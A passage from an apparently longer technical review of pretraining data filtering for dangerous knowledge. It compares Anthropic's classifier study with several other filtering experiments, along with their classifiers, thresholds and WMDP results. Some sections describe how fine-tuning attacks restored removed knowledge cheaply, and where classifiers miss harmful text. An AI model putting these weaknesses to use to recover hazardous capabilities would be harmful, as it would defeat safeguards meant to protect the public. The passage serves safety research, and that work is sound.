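score = 2 − (perplexity with filtering ÷ perplexity without filtering)

If perplexity rose from 10 to 10.2, the score would be 0.98, but even a small increase in perplexity can correspond to a lot of wasted training. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by measuring how far into training the unfiltered model reached the filtered model's performance. Chen and colleagues didn't convert their scores this way, so "no significant drop" is best read as meaning that any drop was too small for their tests to detect.

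Anthropic compared several filters and thresholds before choosing one, and it appears to have used the same tests to make the choice and to report the results. This usually makes the chosen setting look slightly better than it is. That can't explain a drop of this size, but a new run at the 0.939 threshold might well show a drop somewhat smaller than 33%.

### Adding Claude 3.5 Sonnet removed the benefit

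Chen and colleagues ran three filters on the corpus. The first was the fine-tuned classifier alone. The second flagged a document if either the classifier or the named-entity list did. The third ran the classifier and then Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted with the constitution.

The named-entity list made no consistent difference. The researchers suggest the fine-tuned classifier was already catching most documents that contained those names.

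The two-step filter did worse. Accuracy on WMDP rose slightly compared with no filtering. This was unexpected because Sonnet had the highest F1 on the test set, so a filter that used its verdicts should have removed harmful documents more accurately. The researchers then chose the fine-tuned classifier alone.

They offer two possible explanations:

- Real pretraining documents differ from the synthetic answers in the test set, so Sonnet's accuracy there didn't carry over. This is distribution shift.
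- The definition of harm may be too nuanced to convey in a prompt, whereas fine-tuning lets a model learn it from labelled examples.

They tested neither explanation. They could have checked for distribution shift by labelling a few hundred real documents and testing both classifiers on them. They could have checked the prompting explanation by adding labelled examples to Sonnet's prompt, or fine-tuning Sonnet on the same data as the small model, and then repeating the run.

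Earlier evidence from Anthropic fits the idea that prompting is the weaker method. Sharma and colleagues compared chat classifiers fine-tuned from Claude 3.5 Haiku with the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which they prompted with instructions alone, with instructions to reason first, or with 32 examples from the training data. The fine-tuned classifiers blocked more jailbreaks and added fewer refusals in ordinary use than Sonnet did with any of these prompts. However, the attackers in those conversations were trying to evade detection, so the result may not carry over to pretraining documents.

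The structure of the filter suggests another explanation, which Chen and colleagues don't discuss. If the two-step filter removed a document only when both classifiers flagged it, Sonnet could keep documents that the small classifier had flagged but couldn't remove any others. Suppose, for example, that the small classifier flags 1,000 documents, of which 500 are harmful, and Sonnet confirms 300 of the 1,000, of which 280 are harmful. Precision rises from 50% to 93%, but 220 harmful documents that the small classifier had flagged stay in the corpus.

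Those 220 could matter a lot. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to keep it from learning Spanish by removing the Spanish stories. When they left even a few in the corpus, the model's loss on Spanish dropped quickly, meaning that it was learning the language anyway. A two-step filter with high precision and poor recall could fail in the same way, even if Sonnet classified most real documents correctly. Developers who use a compute-intensive guard model to double-check a lighter one should therefore measure how many harmful documents the second check returns to the corpus.

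Poor recall explains why WMDP accuracy did not fall, but it does not explain the rise, which may be noise. An error of 0.4 points in accuracy is about 0.05 on the relative scale, so a score slightly above 1 is hard to distinguish from 1. The replacement documents from the larger pool might also have contained a little useful biology.

Whatever the cause, the ranking on the test set did not predict the ranking in pretraining. Published scores for chat guard models come from similar tests, so a developer choosing between two of them based on a few hundredths of F1 could easily choose the worse corpus filter. This is a single case, and the two classifiers were nearly tied on the test set, so F1 may still be useful for telling a good classifier from a bad one.

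### Whether Anthropic reused a chat classifier

Chen and colleagues write that they fine-tuned a language model on labelled harmful and harmless data, and they cite the chat paper for details and an example constitution. This describes reusing the chat classifier's training method. They don't claim to have run Claude's own safety classifier on the training data, though the label "constitutional classifier" may suggest it.

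The corpus classifier's size supports the same reading, since it is much smaller than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku, the models Sharma and colleagues used to build the chat systems they tested. Anthropic doesn't mention scanning a corpus in its description of its newer chat system.

Six of the eleven people who wrote the pretraining study also worked on the chat paper, where they had remarked that filtering pretraining data "lacks the flexibility" of chat classifiers. Blockchain News, in *Anthropic Uses Claude 3 Sonnet Small Model to Efficiently Detect and Remove*, relayed an Anthropic post on X that described the corpus classifier as a small model from the Claude 3 Sonnet series. This is weak evidence because the site is an aggregator. If the description is right, both projects used models from that series, since Sharma and colleagues had trained experimental chat classifiers from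 models of five sizes in the series to see how size affected robustness. Chen and colleagues might have run one of those classifiers on documents or trained a new one, but Anthropic has not published anything that shows which they did.

What the experiment shows depends on the classifier's training data. If the classifier learned only from questions and chatbot answers, the experiment would be the best available evidence that this skill carries over from chats to documents, because filtering the pretraining corpus with it cut above-chance accuracy on WMDP by a third. If Chen and colleagues generated articles and reports to train it, the experiment shows only that written rules are a good way to produce training data for a document filter. In either case, the classifier learned from a narrow CBRN constitution, so the result is only weak evidence about guard models with broad policies, such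 as Llama Guard or AEGIS.

### Details that Anthropic didn't publish

Several other omissions make the result hard to reproduce or to compare with other filters:

- Chen and colleagues call the language models "medium" in size and don't give the number of weights. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* reports that filtering has a larger effect on larger models, so the 33% can't safely be transferred to a model of another size.
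- They don't give the share of the corpus that the filter removed. A filter that takes out 0.1% of documents for this gain would be a bargain, and one that takes out 10% would be hard to justify for many developers, even with replacement text available.
- They don't explain how the classifier handled long documents, so it is unclear whether these had more chances than short ones to pass 0.939.
- The researchers don't report the number of items in the synthetic test set or the proportion that were harmful, so nobody can convert the F1 scores into false-positive rates.
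- They don't publish the CBRN constitution they used, only a reference to the chemical-weapons example in the chat paper.

Of these, only the constitution would be at all risky to publish.

### Later work

Anthropic doesn't appear to have repeated the experiment publicly with a newer classifier or a larger model. Its researchers and their collaborators have instead worked on alternatives to filtering. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* (2026) refers to the 2025 study and calls filtering "a blunt instrument" because it produces a model with a fixed set of abilities. A developer who wants one version with advanced virology for a vetted laboratory and another without it has to train two models.

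The proposed alternative, Gradient-Routed Auxiliary Modules (GRAM), adds a small group of extra neurons to the network for each dual-use subject. When the model trains on virology text, it uses all its general knowledge to make predictions, but the resulting updates go mostly to the virology neurons. The developer can later keep or delete each group, so one training run with four subjects gives sixteen possible models.

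Roland and colleagues compared GRAM with filtering on models of 50 million to 5 billion weights and found that GRAM removed virology about as well as filtering did. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models, measured relative to the training compute of an unfiltered model, widened as the models grew. But in absolute terms, larger filtered models were still better at the removed subject than smaller ones.

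GRAM also needs a classifier to identify text about virology, so a poor classifier remains a problem. Roland and colleagues tested how much this matters by removing the labels from half of all the training data, chosen at random. The filtered model trained on the unlabelled text as if it were ordinary, much as it would if a classifier caught only half the harmful documents. GRAM left the model with considerably less hazardous knowledge than filtering did, because unlabelled text still tended to train the relevant group of neurons. However, a chat classifier's misses on web text would follow a pattern, such as always passing dry technical prose, and Roland and colleagues list errors of that kind as an open question.

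Chen and colleagues had asked for tests of whether an attacker could restore the lost knowledge by fine-tuning a filtered model on harmful text. Shilov and colleagues, who include one of the 2025 study's researchers, ran such a test using biology as a stand-in for harmful knowledge. They removed biology articles from English Wikipedia and trained a model with 254 million parameters on the rest. The model needed 85 million tokens of biology text to match an unfiltered model, compared with 13 million for a model whose biology knowledge they had suppressed after training.

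That is an improvement over suppression, but an attacker may be able to overcome it cheaply. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, cite Anthropic's experiment among the evidence that filtering can weaken a model selectively. They found the same in models trained on protein sequences, but fine-tuning on the removed viral proteins restored the lost performance of their largest model, which has 3 billion weights, for between 47 and 79 dollars of computing time. They had identified the viral proteins from database records, without a text classifier, so better classification would probably not have made the safeguard much more durable. The attacker does need the removed data, which may be harder to collect for weapons chemistry than for viral proteins.

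It is also unclear whether Anthropic filters CBRN text out of the pretraining data for its commercial models. Shilov and colleagues list Anthropic among the developers that have adopted pretraining filtering. In its public summary of Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic says it used "several data cleaning and filtering methods, including deduplication and classification". The classification could involve a classifier derived from the 2025 one, or one that only measures page quality.

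## Pretraining experiments with classifiers trained on documents

Anthropic built its corpus classifier with a method designed for chats. Four other teams built classifiers specifically for documents, filtered a corpus with them, and pretrained language models on the remaining documents. A reused chat classifier is worth using only if it performs about as well as these filters.

### Biology papers, rewritten papers and web pages

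O'Brien and colleagues started with two sets of papers that WMDP's makers had taken from PubMed, a database of biomedical research. One set has 24,453 papers with knowledge relevant to biological threats, and the other has 66,360 on general biology. A classifier trained only on papers might fail on lecture notes or news stories, so the researchers had a small Llama model rewrite every threat-related paper as a lecture transcript, an exam and an article. They also had a larger Llama model label about 75,000 web pages that their blocklist had flagged.

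The resulting training set has 67,517 threat-related documents and 130,667 harmless ones. Only about a tenth of the threat-related documents are real web pages, compared with two fifths of the harmless ones. This imbalance could teach a classifier to treat looking like a web page as a sign that a document is harmless.

The researchers describe how they trained the ModernBERT classifier but don't give its precision or recall. Because the classifier reviews only documents that the blocklist has flagged, the two together can't catch more than the 98% of target documents that the blocklist caught in testing.

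Running the ModernBERT classifier, which has 395 million weights, on the documents flagged by the blocklist took about 0.25% of the compute used to train the language model. A guard model with seven billion weights would need roughly 18 times as much compute for the same documents, or about 4% of the training compute. Without the blocklist, the guard model would have to process the whole corpus, which would take about a quarter of the training compute, not including the compute needed to process the policy in every prompt.

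### What filtering did to WMDP scores

Many of WMDP's biology questions can be guessed from the answer options alone. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer gives 46% accuracy, and that three language models got 50% to 55% right without seeing the questions. They therefore used two harder versions. One drops the 405 questions that all three models guessed correctly, leaving 868. The other, called a cloze test, hides the answer options from the model and checks which of the four it gives the highest probability.

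The table shows accuracy in percent. Random guessing gives 25% on either version. "General" is the average of four tests of ordinary knowledge and reasoning.

| Filter on the main corpus | Filter on the second batch | Harder questions | Cloze | General |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 56.1 |
| Blocklist | Blocklist | 35.4 | 24.4 | 55.5 |
| Blocklist | Blocklist and classifier | 34.0 | 26.8 | 57.9 |
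| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist and classifier | 35.3 | 25.7 | 57.4 |
| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist | 36.8 | 25.2 | 56.2 |

Every filter brought the cloze score close to chance. Adding the classifier to the blocklist hardly changed how much hazardous knowledge the models lost, but it returned harmless documents to the corpus, which seems to have slightly raised the general scores. Most of that gain comes from LAMBADA, where the unfiltered model scores 47.1% in this comparison and 51.9% in another of the paper's tables, so the gain may be noise.

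A filtered model might also score badly because it had seen fewer multiple-choice questions in training. To check this, the researchers trained a filtered and an unfiltered model on almost 99,000 more multiple-choice documents. Both gained about two points on the harder questions, so the gap between them remained.

### Two classifiers for medical text

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* describes a document classifier trained on 128,000 documents labelled by Claude Sonnet 4, about three quarters of them academic and the rest educational web pages. It reached an F1 of 0.94 on web pages. The researchers built it on a small language model they had pretrained on half web text and half PubMed papers. Their results on labelling single tokens support this choice. ModernBERT scored 0.81 on that task, while a model with a sixth as many weights scored 0.83 after pretraining on educational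 web text, and their final model reached 0.89. A general-purpose guard model has more weights than any of these but has not had this specialised pretraining.

The researchers then trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. With document filtering, the largest model predicted medical text as poorly as an unfiltered model trained with about a thirtieth of the compute. With token filtering, it did as poorly as an unfiltered model trained with less than 1/7,000 of the compute. For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering also reduced ability in biology less, because it could remove one medical sentence from a page and keep the rest.

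*DETER* uses a simpler classifier, a logistic regression (a weighted sum converted into a probability). For training data, the researchers had Qwen3, an open-weight language model, label 50,000 educational web pages, with five votes on each. Its labels had an F1 of 0.89 on 300 pages that the researchers had labelled by hand. An existing embedding model turned each piece of a page into a list of numbers, and the researchers averaged these lists to get the classifier's input for that page.

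This classifier's F1 was only 0.78, but its AUC was 0.98, so it ranked medical pages above others very reliably. The table gives three possible cutoffs. Figures marked "about" are inferred from the published ones.

| Share of the corpus removed | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.94 | 0.51 |
| About 11% (best F1) | About 0.72 | 0.85 |
| 20% | 0.45 | 0.99 |

These figures imply that roughly 9% of the corpus is medical. Moving from the cutoff with the best F1 to the 20% cutoff catches nearly all the remaining medical pages, but it also removes about six harmless pages for each one. The researchers accepted that loss for filtering. They used the 5% cutoff to select the most clearly medical text, which they actively trained the model against during pretraining. They wanted precision there because a harmless page in that set would do more damage than one merely missing from the corpus.

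### Ten thousand steps of fine-tuning

Filtering is most valuable for open-weight models if an attacker can't easily restore what it removed. O'Brien and colleagues attacked their models by fine-tuning them on two passes over the 24,453 threat-related papers. The attack took about 10,000 steps, 305 million tokens, and 17 hours on two high-end Nvidia chips. They report that the filtered models resisted it throughout, more than ten times longer than models protected only after pretraining. The main comparison was with circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal representations of harmful text. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text undid circuit breaking but did not change the filtered models' scores on biological threats.

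The attack data came from the same papers as the blocklist and most of the classifier's threat-related examples, so they matched the filter well. An attacker would have to collect a similar dataset, which O'Brien and colleagues think would be harder than finding the compute. WMDP's datasets and questions cost over $200,000 to make. No model in the study resisted an attacker who combined fine-tuning with pasting the relevant passage into the prompt.

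*DETER* reports a result that seems to contradict this one but is compatible with it. After training on only about 100,000 tokens of PubMed text, roughly a three-thousandth of the data in O'Brien and colleagues' attack, its one-billion-weight filtered model predicted PubMed text as well as the unfiltered model did. But a model can quickly pick up the style and vocabulary of medical papers. When the 521-million-weight filtered model reached the same point, its loss on medical exam questions was still 1.54 above the unfiltered model's, slightly worse than the gap of 1.37 before the attack. The attack had restored its ability to predict medical prose, but not its ability to answer medical questions. The models in the two studies also differ in size and subject.

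### Filtering general harm

Maini and colleagues chose a target closer to a guard model's policy. They had GPT-4o-mini score web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 for harms of every kind, with a short reason for each score, then fine-tuned a small embedding model on about 10,000 labelled examples. They also ran Qwen 2.5, a general-purpose model with seven billion weights, on the pretraining data using the scoring instructions. They gave each page the higher of the two models' scores to miss as few harmful pages as possible. They compared the classifiers on held-out GPT-4o-mini labels, so the accuracy they measured is agreement with another language model, as it was for HarmFormer.

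Their finished model, with 1.7 billion weights, combined several changes to pretraining, but they did test filtering separately. They trained each version of the model, tuned it to refuse harmful requests, fine-tuned it on school mathematics problems, and measured how often it complied with harmful requests:

| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only pages scored 0 | 43.8% |
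| Pages scored 1 to 3 added back, rewritten with context | 33.6% |
| Refusals based on the worst pages also added | 25.1% |
| Moral lessons based on the worst pages also added | 20.0% |

Filtering alone made the model less safe by this measure. The large improvement the paper highlights, to about 8%, also depended on marking harmful passages with a special tag and steering the model away from that tag when it generated text. The filter in this test removed every page with any sign of risk. Removing only pages scored 4 or 5 might have worked better.

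O'Brien and colleagues ran further attacks on Maini and colleagues' models and found that the filtered versions weren't consistently harder to corrupt. They suggest that filtering works for knowledge, which depends on precise facts found in few documents, but not for tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with a crime. A model doesn't need special facts to agree to a harmful request. This explanation fits the evidence, but nobody has tested it by filtering for both in the same model. If it is right, chat classifiers are less promising as pretraining filters, because most of the categories in a typical guard policy concern tendencies.

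### Whether a weak classifier can filter at high recall

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* argues that even a bad classifier can make a good filter if the developer sets a very low threshold and trains a large enough model. Such a threshold removes nearly all the target text, which in this paper is medical, and a smaller share of everything else. A large model can learn general abilities from what remains, but too little medical text is left for it to learn much medicine. The argument is attractive for chat classifiers because a developer could make up for their inaccuracy by deleting more text.

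One experiment used the researchers' best classifier, with thresholds that removed more and more tokens. With enough scale, heavier filtering moved the models closer to the goal of poor medical ability and good general ability, though it also lowered performance across the board. So the experiment shows that a good classifier still works when a developer uses it aggressively. A second experiment flipped some of the best classifier's labels at random, and even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. The researchers didn't test a weak classifier at a low threshold.

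*DETER* comes closer, because its filter caught 99% of medical pages even though its classifier has a middling F1. But the researchers didn't train a model on the corpus that would remain after filtering at the best-F1 threshold, so their warning about medical pages that get past the filter is based on Shilov and colleagues' experiments.

The best direct evidence comes from O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist. Its F1 on their mixed test set was 0.61, which would be a poor score for any guard model, yet filtering with it alone reduced the cloze score to chance. They also released a model trained on data filtered with the ModernBERT threshold at 0.5 instead of 0.0105, which removed 2% of the second batch instead of 5%, but their results table doesn't include it. Testing that model would show how much a less aggressive threshold weakens the effect of filtering.

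The blocklist was weak only in precision. Its recall was excellent, because its terms came from thousands of papers on the target subject. A chat classifier may have the opposite weakness. Suppose one ranks 80% of harmful documents above every harmless one, but scores the other 20%, which are dry technical texts, no higher than ordinary pages. If *f* is the share of harmless documents that the developer is willing to remove, then:

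recall = 0.8 + 0.2 × *f*

A threshold that removes a tenth of the harmless documents catches 82% of the harmful ones. Removing half of the harmless documents raises recall to 90%, and reaching 99% would require removing 95% of them. Lowering the threshold helps when the classifier is uncertain about harmful documents, but not when it can't recognise them.

For toxicity, a chat classifier probably recognises most of what the developer wants to remove, so a low threshold could work, though it would also remove harmless text, as Welbl and colleagues found when they filtered with Perspective. There is little reason to expect a low threshold to work for weapons knowledge. Guard models miss many harmful passages inside long texts, and Granite HAP couldn't separate dual-use biology from benign biology at all. A developer can check for this problem with the labelled sample used to set the threshold.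 If recall levels off early as the threshold falls, the classifier doesn't recognise some of the text it is meant to remove.

A developer might have the chat classifier label documents and train a new model on those labels, hoping it will catch what the chat classifier misses. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* reports a test of this idea with a deliberately weak medical classifier as the teacher. The student was better than its teacher at labelling single tokens but consistently worse at labelling whole documents.

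A chat classifier that rechecks the documents a blocklist flags could also return harmful ones to the corpus, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet may have done in Anthropic's two-step filter. O'Brien and colleagues limited this risk by setting a very low threshold, so their filter returned only documents that the classifier scored as almost certainly harmless. Removing every document that either the blocklist or the chat classifier flags would be safer.

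### Comparing the studies

The table sets these experiments beside Anthropic's. HarmFormer is missing because its developers haven't trained a language model on text that it filtered.

| Study | Classifier's training text | Target | Largest model | Text removed | Effect of filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Labelled harmful and harmless text, origin unpublished | CBRN weapons | "Medium" | Unpublished | WMDP accuracy fell from 33.7% to 30.8% |
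| O'Brien and colleagues, blocklist and classifier | Biology papers, rewritten papers, web pages | Biological threats | 6.9 billion weights | 5% of documents in the second batch | Accuracy on harder WMDP biology questions fell from 43.0% to 35.3% |
| Maini and colleagues, filtering only | Web pages scored by a language model | Harm in general | 1.7 billion | Every page scored above 0 | Successful harmful requests rose from 38.8% to 43.8% |
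| *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, documents | Academic texts and educational web pages | Medicine | 1.8 billion | Documents above the best-F1 threshold | Medical ability equal to training with a thirtieth of the compute |
| *DETER*, filtering only | Educational web pages | Medicine | 1.03 billion | 20% of tokens | Loss on medical questions rose by 1.27 |

The last column uses four different measures that can't be reliably converted into one another. Comparisons can mislead even when the measure is the same. On Anthropic's scale, which counts only accuracy above guessing, O'Brien and colleagues' two-stage filter removed 43% of the hazardous knowledge on the harder multiple-choice questions and 93% on the cloze test. Anthropic's figure of 33% comes from a different set of WMDP questions and a model with much less knowledge to begin with. These results therefore don't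 show that a classifier trained on biology papers beats a constitutional one.

Some targets are also harder to identify than others. Medicine makes up a large share of an educational corpus and has a distinctive vocabulary, while instructions for weapons are rare and often resemble legitimate science. Filtering has more effect on larger models, and the models in these experiments range from one billion to nearly seven billion weights.

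The classifiers' scores are also hard to compare. Anthropic's classifier and the one in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* both have an F1 of 0.94, but Anthropic measured it on a language model's answers to exam questions, while the paper measured it on web pages. *DETER*'s classifier has a lower F1 on nearly the same medical task, perhaps partly because few pages in its random test sample are medical.

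To rank the classifiers, a team would have to change only the filter and keep the corpus, target and language model fixed. This is expensive at full scale: O'Brien and colleagues did their pretraining runs under a $476,000 compute contract. It would be cheaper to build on *DETER*, which has public code and whose smallest models, with 113 million weights, were trained on a single chip. A team could give a guard model a policy that forbids medical text, remove the 20% of *DETER*'s corpus that it scores highest, train a model on the rest, and compare that model with *DETER*'s filtered one.
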